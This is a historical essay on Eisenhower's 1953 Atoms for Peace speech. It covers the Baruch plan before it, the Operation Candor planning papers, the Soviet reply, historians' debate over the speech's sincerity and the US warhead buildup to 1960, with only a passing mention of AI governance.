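# Atoms for Peace: a state's responsible-technology campaign during an arms buildup, and what it suggests about AI

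## What was Atoms for Peace?

Atoms for Peace was a proposal by President Dwight D. Eisenhower, and later a US government programme, to share the civilian uses of nuclear energy with other countries. He proposed it in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He asked the states that held uranium and bomb material to give part of it to a new international agency, which would distribute it for research, medicine, farming and electricity. That agency began work in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By then the United States was already supplying friendly countries with small reactors, fuel and training under bilateral "agreements for cooperation".

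While the United States offered the world peaceful nuclear technology, it also expanded its arsenal, from about a thousand nuclear weapons to about twenty thousand during Eisenhower's eight years in office. Historians still disagree about how the two efforts fitted together. The episode is relevant to artificial intelligence because several governments now present themselves as careful stewards of AI while they hurry its development.

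### How one technology gives both electricity and bombs

Reactors and atomic bombs both get their energy from fission. A neutron strikes a heavy nucleus, which splits and releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these can split other nuclei. In a reactor, operators keep the process steady, so that each fission leads on average to one more. In a bomb, the number of fissions multiplies until the device blows itself apart, within about a millionth of a second. Both need fissionable material, in practice uranium or plutonium.

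Mined uranium is a poor explosive because only about 0.7 per cent of it is the isotope U-235, which splits easily. Nearly all the rest is the heavier U-238, which mostly does not. Enrichment raises the share of U-235 by sorting the two isotopes, which is slow and costly because they are chemically identical. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent U-235, and bombs usually need about 90 per cent. Natural uranium holds about 140 atoms of U-238 for every atom of U-235. At 4 per cent there are 24, and at 20 per cent only 4, so a plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel has already done most of the sorting that a bomb requires. Specialists call uranium at 20 per cent or above highly enriched.

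Plutonium, which is made in the reactor itself, offers a second route to a bomb. When U-238 in the fuel absorbs a neutron, it turns within days into plutonium-239, which splits as readily as U-235. Every reactor with U-238 in its fuel makes some. Because plutonium and uranium are different elements, chemists can dissolve the used fuel and separate them without sorting isotopes. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium.

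Most of the reactors that the United States gave away were research reactors, small machines that make neutrons for experiments, medical isotopes and the training of engineers. Most generate no electricity. Whether one brings its owner closer to a bomb depends on its size and its fuel. As a rule of thumb, a reactor fueled with natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Making six kilograms would take more than sixteen years of constant running at one megawatt, but about five months at forty megawatts. A reactor fueled with highly enriched uranium makes very little plutonium, since its fuel contains little U-238, but the fresh fuel may itself be close to bomb material. Any research reactor also leaves its owner with people who know how to run one.

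### The plan that failed in 1946

Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace was the second large American proposal for keeping atomic energy peaceful. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to do this. The first American proposal began with a committee led by Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, and a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its scientific guide. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* describes the board's central idea as an international authority that would own and run the dangerous parts of the industry, rather than send inspectors to watch national plants. According to an article by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the board also thought that a body that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise a threat.

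Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, presented the plan on 14 June 1946. The Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) gives the speech in full. Under the plan, the authority would control uranium and thorium supplies, manage every plant making fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. This would simplify inspection, because any such plant run by anyone else would be an obvious violation. Baruch classed research reactors as safe and would have opened them to all nations under licence. He warned that a state that seized a peaceful industrial plant might have a bomb in twelve months.

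Two of Baruch's conditions caused the trouble. The first, which he had added to the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme, was certain punishment for violators, with no veto for the great powers in the Security Council. The second was that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order, with a treaty banning nuclear weapons first and measures to check compliance afterwards. His proposal kept the veto. Neither side changed its position. American officials feared Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was going home, and they would not give up the bomb without controls. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the American plan a device for keeping the US nuclear monopoly.

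Papers from Stalin's files show a more calculating Soviet position than the public one. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Molotov told Stalin in November 1946 that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for omitting international control, and Stalin agreed to add permanent inspection. This was probably a small concession for him. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

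The Commission adopted its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported the vote from the scene on 30 December. The Energy Department's history gives the 31st, the day the report reached the Security Council. The Soviet veto made adoption there impossible. Token debate continued into 1948 while the United States and the Soviet Union worked on their atomic weapons.

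### From the first Soviet bomb to the end of 1953

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a plutonium device, on 29 August 1949 in Kazakhstan. Burr (2009), drawing on declassified files, recounts that American intelligence had named mid-1953 as the most probable date, and repeated that estimate three days before President Harry Truman announced the test on 23 September. Filters on an American weather aircraft had picked up debris from the explosion. In *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, Truman (1949) said that other nations' mastery of the new force "was to be expected", but his administration acted less calmly. In January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. The end of the American nuclear monopoly helped to prompt NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950 that called for a vast increase in military spending.

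A hydrogen or thermonuclear bomb uses a fission explosion to heat and compress light elements until their nuclei fuse. Designers can increase its power almost without limit by adding fuel. The first American device, exploded on 1 November 1952, released 10.4 megatons according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, about 450 times the energy of the Nagasaki bomb, and destroyed the island on which it stood. On 12 August 1953 the Soviet Union exploded a 400-kiloton device, about seventeen times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. Atomic Archive's *Joe 4/RDS-6s* attributes only 15 to 20 per cent of that energy to fusion, so the Soviet design was well short of the American one.

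The political situation had changed too. Eisenhower, a former Supreme Allied Commander in Europe, took office in January 1953. Stalin died on 5 March, and his successors began to speak of settling disputes by negotiation. An armistice stopped the fighting in Korea in July. By the autumn the Soviet government had signalled that it would attend a meeting of the four powers that occupied Germany. Eisenhower thus had new Soviet leaders to address, and the weapon he had to discuss was far more destructive than the one Baruch had talked about.

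### The speech of 8 December 1953

Eisenhower opened by telling the delegates that he had first planned these thoughts for the American people. The remark reflected Operation Candor, the administration's plan to speak frankly to the public about the arms race. The Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953) contains the full text, in which he sets out his plan for an agency about three quarters of the way through.

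The first part of Eisenhower's speech is a warning. The United States had set off 42 test explosions since July 1945. Its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and hydrogen weapons ran to millions of tons of TNT. The American stockpile, "which, of course, increases daily", had many times the explosive force of all the bombs and shells of the Second World War. Atomic weapons had "virtually achieved conventional status" in the American forces. By saying "of course", Eisenhower treated the continuing buildup as obvious, even in a speech about peace.

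He then said that Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union also had the secret. He concluded that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually share the knowledge, and that superiority in numbers could not by itself protect anyone from a surprise attack. American warning and defence systems would grow, he said, but no amount of spending could make cities safe. He also warned that the United States could lay waste to any attacker's land, but immediately added that this was not the country's true purpose.

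After discussing Germany, Austria, Korea and the coming four-power talks, he turned to a recent General Assembly resolution suggesting that the main powers hold private talks on disarmament. (The Library's copy of the speech dates the resolution 18 November. The IAEA's copy, Eisenhower (1953), *Atoms for Peace Speech*, correctly gives the date as 28 November and the number as 715.) He said the United States would join such talks at once and would bring a new idea to them.

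Eisenhower proposed that the governments principally involved, including the Soviet Union, begin making joint contributions of normal uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles, "to the extent permitted by elementary prudence", to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material, and scientists would devise conditions that made it almost immune to surprise seizure. Its more important duty would be to allot the material to peaceful work, especially bringing electricity to regions that lacked it. The governments would settle how much each country contributed in private talks.

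Eisenhower ended with four aims. He would submit to Congress any plan that would

1. encourage research everywhere into peaceful uses, with enough material for all appropriate experiments;
2. begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles;
3. let all peoples see that the great powers cared about human aspirations before armaments;
4. open a new channel for peaceful discussion.

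The third aim concerns what people would see. A government could meet it by giving away reactors, whatever happened to its arsenal.

### What the proposal left out

Nothing in the speech limited weapons. Eisenhower named no ceiling on bombs, no halt to testing and no date for ending production. Baruch had offered to give up the American arsenal on stated conditions, but Eisenhower offered only talks on the arms race, without any terms. Only the second aim touched the stockpiles, and he did not say how much material countries would donate. A donation shrinks a stockpile only if it is larger than what the factories add in the same period. A country that makes 100 units of bomb material a year and gives away 5 still adds 95 to its stockpile. Eisenhower expected the early contributions to be "small in quantity". Defenders of the speech can fairly read it as intending contributions to grow as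 trust did, but the text did not require this.

The plan also left out inspection. Eisenhower said its "great virtue" was that governments could start without the irritation and suspicion that any attempt at complete worldwide inspection would bring. The appeal is understandable, since a dispute over control had sunk the 1946 plan, and a modest scheme may do more good than a thorough one that never starts. But leaving out inspection also removed the part of the earlier plan that dealt with misuse. Eisenhower spoke of protecting the agency's store from seizure, but he didn't say how anyone would check what countries did with the material they received, though Baruch had warned at the United Nations that peaceful plants could help a country build a bomb sooner.

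### What followed, 1954 to 1957

- **30 August 1954.** Eisenhower approved a new Atomic Energy Act. The Act of 1946 had forbidden almost all nuclear sharing with foreign countries. Under the new one, which Idaho National Laboratory describes as a change of direction for American policy, the government could supply nuclear material and equipment to a country that signed an agreement for cooperation and promised to keep them out of weapons.
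- **16 December 1954.** With the international agency still under negotiation, officials set out interim aid of their own. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) lists a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory, to open in March 1955, more courses at Oak Ridge, and help with building research reactors in friendly countries, enriched material included.
- **3 May 1955.** Eisenhower (1955), in *Statement by the President on Approving a Proposed Agreement With Turkey*, announced the first agreement for cooperation under the new Act.
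- **11 June 1955.** Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors in friendly countries.
- **August 1955.** The United Nations held its first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva, where the United States showed delegates a small working reactor.
- **October 1956.** A conference of states at the United Nations approved the agency's founding statute without a dissenting vote, and Eisenhower looked back on his 1953 proposal as having offered "for despair, hope".
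- **July 1957.** The statute came into force and the IAEA began work, as Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* also records, with a double task: to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to discourage the spread of weapons. For the second task its members gave it safeguards, meaning accounts, seals and inspections to show that peaceful material stays peaceful. The fuel bank that Eisenhower had described, stocked from the great powers' own stockpiles, never took on the role he gave it.

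## Was the speech psychological warfare, a sincere offer, or both?

The fuel bank was the main new idea in Eisenhower's proposal, so it matters whether he and his advisers expected it to work. Their papers from 1953 give mixed evidence. Several people with different purposes worked on the speech. The project began as a campaign to warn Americans about the arms race, and the idea of pooling bomb material came late.

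### Operation Candor

The campaign grew out of the work of a disarmament panel that Truman's State Department appointed in April 1952, with Oppenheimer as chairman. The panel first urged the administration not to test a hydrogen device, but the administration tested one that November. The panel finished its final report in January 1953, as Truman was handing over to Eisenhower.

The panel had tried to work out what a large Soviet stockpile would mean. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes on nuclear control, reproduces its estimates. A knockout attack on the Soviet Union would take a number of bombs "well into four figures". The Soviet Union might be able to wreck the American economy beyond recovery with as few as 600 bombs, or it might need 15,000. Much depended on air defence. The panel thought the defenders would for now be lucky to stop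 one attacker in five, and that stopping four in five would be a pleasant surprise. If 600 aircraft carried one bomb each, 480 bombs would arrive in the first case and 120 in the second. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs, it would not matter how many more the United States had.

The panel concluded from this that the great powers should aim for stockpiles and bomber fleets small enough that neither side need fear a sudden knockout, with checks mild enough for Moscow to accept. It also concluded that the government should tell Americans the truth. "The present danger is not of hysteria but of complacency", the members wrote, in a passage Ira Chernus quotes from the published documents in *Candor And Korea*. Chernus points out that candour was also of practical use to them, because a government that had to keep changing its policies would need public support each time and would need people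 to accept higher taxes.

Eisenhower's advisers adopted the idea of candour with the public but did not pursue the arms agreement. In May 1953 a committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy, reported that openness would "secure support of the American people for necessary governmental actions". It also wanted government information programmes to teach that no physical phenomenon is good or bad in itself and that atomic weapons differ from other weapons only in degree. If the public agreed, the committee expected "greater freedom of action" with all of America's military strength. Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, had already agreed in March, during a Council discussion of atomic bombs in Korea, that they must somehow destroy the taboos around using them. According to Chernus, the administration also settled its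 guidance for the UN's disarmament talks in May and decided against any serious initiative there.

Eisenhower put C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare, in charge of Operation Candor. The administration used "psychological warfare" to cover both deeds and messages planned to shift opinion. Jackson had served in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, and had left his job as publisher of *Fortune* in 1952 to join Eisenhower. He wanted Candor to produce a public mood "better adjusted to the fact of an enduring condition of national emergency". James Lambie, who headed the project under him, wrote to the White House chief of staff, Sherman Adams, that "candidness is a mere tool" and that the real purpose was to inspire. Adams agreed and called the project "fiber-toughening for the long pull".

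Because these letters were private, they are good evidence that in the summer of 1953 the people running Candor wanted Americans frightened enough to pay for a long contest and calm enough to go on with it. Eisenhower's remarks to the Council were similar. He asked for vigilance and sobriety without panic, and said that getting more money in taxes would take "a vigorous campaign to educate the people". When George Humphrey, the Treasury Secretary, objected to giving out grim facts before the government could say what it would do about defence, Eisenhower answered that a free government needs a well-informed public. He may well have believed both that the public should be informed and that it had to be persuaded to pay, since a president who thinks the danger is real has no reason to see a conflict between the two.

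The speechwriters struggled to find the right balance. The *Draft Presidential Speech on Atomic Energy* (1953), their third attempt, dated 24 August, would have opened a television series on national security. Eisenhower was to tell viewers that the Soviet stockpile probably ran to three figures and could pass a thousand in a few years, that a surprise attack would always partly succeed, and that "every Main Street in the land" could become the front line. The drafters left blanks for the power of the largest American bomb, the area it would destroy in Washington or St. Louis, and the number of casualties. The draft's "most hopeful word" concerns civil defence, which costs next to nothing and might halve the losses.

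Peaceful uses of the atom appear only in the last pages, where the drafters said the country could have taken them much further if it had been free to put all its energies there. The drafters boasted of 80,000 published pages of American, British and Canadian research and asked where a single matching Soviet page was. They reaffirmed the Baruch plan for international control and proposed neither a new offer to Moscow nor a shared pool.

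### Eisenhower's idea of a shared pool

By that summer the White House had reason to want a more hopeful speech. Eisenhower's "The Chance for Peace" speech in April had won wide praise abroad. In it he listed arms agreements he was ready to make, including international control of atomic energy. On 17 July Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the Cabinet that the public had seen no real follow-up. The Soviet test of 12 August added to the pressure, and Jackson and others thought the Candor drafts too grim to use.

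Jackson later credited Eisenhower with the idea of the pool. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*, he told the journalist Merlo Pusey in 1955 that it first appeared in a memorandum from the president to Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, in August 1953. The dates do not quite fit. The draft of 24 August does not mention a pool, and the State Department's published papers, *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy*, include a memorandum to Strauss from Robert Cutler, the national security adviser, among the documents of mid-September. Either Eisenhower had the idea in the last days of August or Jackson was off by a few weeks. Nothing in the papers contradicts Jackson's more important claim, that the idea came from the president, and Jackson, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological warfare, would have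 had some reason to claim it for himself.

In his reply of 17 September, summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss thought the idea deserved study but was impractical for the time being, because Washington knew too little about Soviet stocks and production. Without that knowledge, the two governments could hardly agree on fair shares. He suggested guarding against theft by diluting the material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb. But he also warned that the pool would do little to slow the Soviet Union if it mastered the hydrogen bomb, since such weapons need far less fissionable material for the same power.

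Eisenhower pressed on with the plan. According to a NuclearPolicy101 lecture, it appealed to him because the United States had far more fissile material and more plants, so it could give some material away and keep its lead, while equal gifts would hurt the Soviet Union badly. If the Americans had material for 1,000 bombs and the Soviets for 100, and each gave up enough for 50, the American stock would fall by 5% and the Soviet stock by half, raising the American advantage from 10 to 1 to 19 to 1. The plan also required no inspectors on either country's soil. Eisenhower and his staff called it "Baruch by the backdoor", a phrase the lecture takes from historian Thomas Soapes's 1980 article *A Cold Warrior Seeks Peace*.

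Draining the Soviet stockpile through the pool would be a quiet way of winning the arms race. Three years later Dulles described the pool to Congress in nearly those terms, as a way to keep the Soviet Union from ever having enough material for "a completely devastating attack". The Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed with him. But this would work only if contributions were large, and Eisenhower proposed small ones to begin with, in shares that Moscow could refuse, so the plan he announced was a weak way to drain the stockpile. Dulles was also speaking after the fact, to legislators who would want to hear about an American advantage.

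### Three requirements for an offer

Jackson's most revealing paper is the White House's *Briefing memo for Saturday's "Candor" breakfast* (1953), which he sent to Eisenhower on 2 October. He had asked six officials for their own views, among them Dulles, Strauss and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and had told them not to send anything their staffs had cooked up. He reported that Eisenhower wanted more in the speech than "attack" and "retaliation", and that it must hold "a tremendous lift for the world". The lift in the current draft was a withdrawal of Russian and Allied forces from Germany, which Jackson thought too little. He wanted a package of proposals that would meet three requirements:

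1. It should contain new proposals that the Russians could accept "if they possess a shred of co-existential reasonableness or desire".
2. If they accepted all or part of it, the Western position must not suffer seriously.
3. If they refused, or dragged their feet for long, people everywhere and not only governments should see that the moral blame for the arms race, "and possibly war, is clearly on the Russians".

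Readers who think the speech was staged usually begin with the third requirement, which is damaging evidence against the offer's sincerity. Two months before the speech, Jackson, its chief planner, was preparing to benefit from a refusal. But the first thing he asked for was terms that a reasonable Soviet government could accept. If he had wanted only a refusal, he would have done better with terms that sounded fair but were impossible to accept, which each side could accuse the other of offering in 1946. Jackson wanted an offer that would help the West, or at least not hurt it, whether the Soviets accepted or refused.

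The memorandum does not mention the pool. Jackson wrote that "What is missing is the 'package'" and suggested that Dulles supply the contents. Strauss had answered Eisenhower's question about shared material two weeks earlier, so Eisenhower thought of the pool before Jackson had written down what an offer should do. The planners then took up the pool for a speech that had to meet Jackson's requirements. It met them well because the Russians could join without giving up much, a small contribution would not weaken the West, and few governments in poorer countries would sympathise with a state that refused to help bring them electricity.

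Jackson's hopes for the speech were not wholly cynical either. He told Eisenhower that it could be the most important pronouncement any president had made, and that "it could also save mankind". He sounds as if he was selling a project to his employer, but he may also have meant what he said.

### Bermuda and the last days before the speech

Eisenhower's staff had been drafting the speech since the spring, months before the UN's invitation. He told the General Assembly that the invitation had reached him in Bermuda in early December, as his conference with the British and French leaders was beginning. Jackson recalled to Pusey that the Americans showed the British and French the text in advance.

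It is harder to say how much the allies changed the speech. The CIA's *Initial World Reaction to President Eisenhower's Address*, a digest of foreign comment, includes a column from the London *Daily Mirror* whose writer, "Cassandra", alleged that Winston Churchill had talked Eisenhower out of "the biggest scare speech in history". The columnist was a steady critic of the United States, and the digest gives no evidence for his claim. He was closer to the truth in alleging that Jackson had instigated the speech as psychological warfare. Decades later, historians with access to the archives made a version of that argument.

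The Soviet government learned of the speech one day ahead. On 7 December the American ambassador in Moscow, Charles Bohlen, told Molotov that Eisenhower would speak about atomic weapons and asked him to give the proposals his attention. CIA's *World Reaction to President Eisenhower's UN Address* records that the Soviet press announced the visit on 12 December. The advance notice was a courtesy and perhaps a signal that Washington was serious, but it left no time for a reply. If agreement had been the only aim, the Americans could have tried the idea out on Moscow in private first. Jackson gave the reason they did not in his October paper. He wanted a televised speech that would reach "the people of the world", and he told the president to limit contact even with the allies' capitals until there was an acceptable draft, by using a personal courier instead of coded embassy cables.

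Eisenhower kept much of Candor's first half as the opening warnings of the final speech. His remark that atomic weapons had almost become conventional matched what the Council's committee, in May, had wanted Americans to believe. Peaceful uses of atomic energy, earlier an afterthought, became the conclusion, which now included the proposed pool.

### Moscow's reply and what the Americans did about it

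The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) told its members in January 1954 that the Soviet response had come in two stages, beginning with the press. Boris Leontyev, a leading commentator on foreign affairs, charged that Eisenhower had "threatened atomic war" and praised a policy of force. Other early commentators complained that he had avoided mentioning the Soviet Union's own atomic proposals and had wanted to scare his listeners, but they conceded that his words would deserve applause if actions followed.

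The official answer reached Bohlen on 21 December and was more careful. Moscow did not reject talks, but it made the pool part of its own much larger disarmament plan, which left the Americans to argue about which plan should come first. Eisenhower's advisers had been watching public opinion as closely as the diplomacy, and they worried that the Soviet note was now freshest in people's minds.

In a letter of 29 December Jackson, in *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*, told Eisenhower how he had met the problem. He had called a meeting the day before of officials from State, Defense, the CIA, the Atomic Energy Commission and the board that coordinated such operations. Someone filed the record of it under "Wheaties Exploitation", Wheaties being the breakfast cereal and the project's nickname. Jackson handed round a paper in which he denied that the Soviets had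 scored a victory:

- Their line was "exactly the line that we had anticipated weeks if not months ago".
- It was about the only one open to them, short of admitting that "they had been hopelessly trapped".

This is the closest the planners came to writing that they had not expected Moscow to accept. But Jackson had a motive to exaggerate. Colleagues were calling the Soviet note "diabolically clever", and he was trying to cheer them up by claiming to have foreseen it. His October paper partly supports this claim, because its third requirement covers "prolonged foot-dragging", which fairly describes what he thought he was seeing. Still, preparing for such a reply doesn't show that he was sure it would come, and even less that he wanted it.

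Jackson also proposed that Strauss or Dulles give a half-hour broadcast on what the proposal was and was not. He wanted a diplomat at the United Nations, "not American, and I have a hunch not British either", perhaps the French representative, to criticise the Soviet tactic. Officials should leak the news that a task force was at work, without its details. He thought a power reactor in Berlin, which a blockade could not cut off as it could fuel deliveries, would have an "absolutely electrifying" effect. The US Information Agency (USIA), which ran American publicity abroad, had already started. In *President's UN Speech* (1953), an instruction of 24 December, USIA told its posts to launch a campaign at once about what atomic energy could mean in people's daily lives, and not to stress that the idea or the material was American.

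Officials at the same meeting disagreed over what Eisenhower had offered. Robert Bowie of the State Department held that the United States was now ready to work out atomic disarmament with the Soviets without waiting for agreement on conventional forces. He relied on the words of the speech and on what Dulles had understood at two planning meetings before Bermuda. Frank Nash of the Defense Department called this "defense suicide". He argued that the Soviet side had more soldiers and conventional arms, and that American planning and spending were moving towards "genuine reliance on atomic weapons", both on battlefields and for attacks on Soviet territory.

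Jackson sided with Nash for the time being. He told the meeting that Eisenhower had never intended purely atomic disarmament, and that it was ridiculous to build such a policy on a single phrase. He added that the president had never meant "to interfere with the planned build-up of our military atomic situation". He said the important thing was to keep repeating that the proposal was to start pooling material for peaceful purposes, "no matter how small the beginning", and to refuse to let Moscow mix it up with "old disarmament spinach". He also warned Eisenhower that the two departments disagreed very deeply and that only the president could settle the matter.

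In his letter, Jackson was describing Eisenhower's own views to him, and Eisenhower did not fully agree. According to the Eisenhower Foundation, Eisenhower replied two days later that he wanted work on Jackson's recommendations to begin at once, provided Dulles and Strauss agreed, but he had reservations about one of Jackson's arguments and raised wider questions about American nuclear strategy. We therefore can't safely treat every sentence in the letter as Eisenhower's own view. But Jackson's account of the buildup agrees with the speech, in which Eisenhower did not offer to halt it.

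Meanwhile Dulles was trying to get talks started. On the day of Jackson's letter, Dulles (1953), in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, asked Bohlen to see Molotov again and tell him that Dulles would welcome an early exchange on the time, place and manner of the discussions. Dulles had hoped to raise the matter in person at the four-power meeting in Berlin, and when the powers postponed the meeting he suggested starting earlier in Washington. He marked the telegram top secret and for Bohlen's eyes only, so it can hardly have been for show.

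The two sides held private talks in 1954 but did not agree. Soviet officials doubted that distributing reactors, which make plutonium, could slow the spread of bombs. Jackson told Pusey that by the end of that year the original pool had become a different plan, named after Lodge and Dulles, with different rules for allotting and managing the material.

### What the historians make of it

Historians of the speech mostly accept these facts but disagree about which of them matter. Martin Medhurst, a scholar of rhetoric, argued in *Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Speech* (1987) that the president and his writers carefully crafted the speech as Cold War rhetoric to win a psychological victory over the Soviet Union. Drawing on the drafts and Jackson's papers, including the October memorandum, he concluded that it addressed different audiences in different ways. On this reading, the account of American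 firepower warned Moscow, and the offer of the pool put Soviet leaders at a disadvantage whether they accepted or refused.

Jackson's third requirement and his remark about the trap strongly support Medhurst's argument. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the speech had only Jackson's purposes. The pool was Eisenhower's idea, and Strauss first examined it as a practical question about stockpiles, without considering how an audience would receive it. It is also unclear whether accepting the offer would have harmed the Soviet Union much, since the first contributions were to be so small.

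Chernus focuses on the speech's American audience. In *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (2002), the book that *Candor And Korea* condenses, he argues that the speech grew out of the problem of managing fear. Americans who feared too little would not pay for the Cold War, while those who feared too much might panic or lose heart for a struggle without an end. The administration needed to keep the threat in front of people and offer relief from it at the same time, and Chernus thinks the December speech did this better than any before. The letters of Jackson, Lambie and Adams are excellent evidence that the administration saw this need. Chernus has to infer more about how the speech met it, since the letters concern a television series that never aired, and Eisenhower delivered the replacement to foreign diplomats and changed its main point.

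The same difficulty applies more sharply to Tommy Song's 2023 *Time* article, *'Atoms for Peace' Was Never All That Peaceful*, which argues that the White House crafted the speech to win support for a bigger arsenal and to play down the image of the United States as a "bloodstained empire". This is close to how the planners of Operation Candor described it, and it also fits the August draft, which promised to keep American superiority in atomic weapons. Song quotes a Pentagon official who thought in 1953 that people would accept the atomic bomb "far more readily" if atomic energy were doing constructive work at the same time. The quotation shows that somebody in the government had the idea, but not that Eisenhower proposed the pool for that reason. Jackson's letter suggests that the military already had its "previously agreed-upon goals" for the buildup, with or without a speech.

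In *Total Cold War* (2006), Kenneth Osgood treats Atoms for Peace as a propaganda campaign that the administration ran at home and abroad. His case rests largely on what government agencies did with the speech after Eisenhower gave it. USIA, for example, sent out its instruction three days after the Soviet answer, before anyone had settled how a pool would work. Publicity certainly got ahead of policy, but governments also publicise offers they mean, so a large campaign doesn't show whether this one was sincere.

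John Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism, and Scientific Intelligence* (2006) shows how American officials used scientific exchange, above all the Geneva conference of 1955, to gain influence and to learn what Soviet scientists were doing. This is good evidence of why the government thought the programme worth continuing, but much weaker evidence of the purpose of the December 1953 speech. Officials often find uses for a policy that its author never had in mind, and the planning papers from autumn 1953 are about stockpiles, blame and hope.

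Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl, who wrote the Atomic Energy Commission's official account of the period, think Eisenhower was really looking for a way out of the arms race. Early in their *Official History of the USAEC*, Commission staff bring him the top-secret report on the first hydrogen test. One of them wants to remind him that the law will have to change if private industry is to build reactors, but he is thinking about the weapon. The Eisenhower Library takes a similar view and writes of a "moral imperative" to warn the world. Both the Library, which keeps the president's papers, and the Commission, which ran the programme, have some interest in a favourable account.

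The strongest evidence that the offer was sincere is the order of events. Eisenhower learned what a hydrogen bomb could do before he took office, listened to a panel that told him a larger arsenal would not save the country, and returned to the idea of a uranium pool after his own expert had called it impractical. If he had wanted only publicity, he could have made easier offers. But sincerity does not explain well why a president who believed the arms race was leading to disaster offered small gifts of uranium and left the race itself to talks for which his own government had no agreed position.

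### Was the offer meant?

An insincere offer should collapse, or embarrass the government that made it, if the other side accepts. This one would probably have survived acceptance. Jackson's first two requirements were aimed at this, Strauss had worked on safe storage, and State, Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission set up a working group to settle the practical details. But the group was still working on those details in late December, more than two weeks after the speech. If Molotov had accepted on 9 December, the Americans could not have told him how much material they would give. When asked at a press conference, Eisenhower said only "a decent proportion".

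A second sign of sincerity is whether officials pursue an offer in private, and here the evidence favours a sincere offer. It includes Dulles's secret telegram and Jackson's agreement to a request from the British ambassador, Roger Makins, that private talks should really be private and not go to the UN's disarmament committee. Yet in the same week Jackson was planning to leak news of the task force's work. He seems to have seen no conflict between keeping the talks secret and publicising the Americans' readiness to hold them.

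An offer is more believable when it requires a sacrifice, because a bluffer would not make one. The pool required little sacrifice from the United States. Atomic disarmament ahead of conventional disarmament, which Nash called "defense suicide," would have required much more, and Jackson made sure nobody thought the president had offered it. The papers therefore give little support to the claim that Eisenhower was offering to give anything up in the arms race. They do support the narrower claim Jackson made for the meeting, that Soviet participation in even a small pool might start "a new spirit" on which later agreements could build.

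Someone can sincerely want a first step and also be glad to look good if the other side won't take it. A person in a lawsuit may offer a settlement she would be happy to see accepted, knowing that the judge will think worse of an opponent who refuses it. Her lawyer may care more about the judge than she does. Eisenhower and Jackson seem to have differed in roughly this way, with the president more interested in the idea and his adviser in its effect. Since "psychological warfare", as they used the term, included deeds, a real offer suited Jackson's purpose, and he wanted it to be real enough that people would believe it. The reactor in Berlin appealed to him because it meant "matching words with action".

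To judge which motive mattered more, we can look at the points where seeking an agreement conflicted with winning over public opinion. Before the speech, a quiet approach to Moscow would have been better for reaching an agreement, but the planners chose the General Assembly and its cameras to reach the public, and gave Molotov a day's notice. After the Soviet reply, an agreement would have required an American position on the disarmament questions Moscow had raised. Jackson chose to protect public opinion by getting people to forget those questions, although Dulles kept the diplomatic channel open.

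Eisenhower had told reporters that the Soviet Union would have to be part of the plan. But Jackson's paper of 28 December shows that, within a week of the Soviet answer, he was ready to go ahead with the half of the proposal that did not need the Soviets. He wanted a senator to explore American action without them, and he wanted the British and Canadians to promise to help supply and finance a reactor whether or not Moscow took part.

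## How fast did the American arsenal grow, and did the peace campaign help it grow?

In December 1953, when Jackson told his colleagues that Eisenhower had never meant to interfere with the planned buildup, the United States had fewer than two thousand nuclear warheads. Seven years later it had more than eighteen thousand. The government kept these totals secret until the 1990s. The first three columns below come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*, and the last is calculated by division.

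| Year | Warheads | Total explosive power (megatons) | Average per warhead (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,169 | 73 | 0.06 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 1.2 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 3.2 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1.1 |

Between 1953 and 1960 the number of American warheads grew about 16-fold, or roughly 49 per cent a year. Their total explosive power grew about 281-fold, more than doubling in an average year. It rose from the equivalent of seven of the hydrogen devices that the United States exploded in 1952 to the equivalent of almost two thousand.

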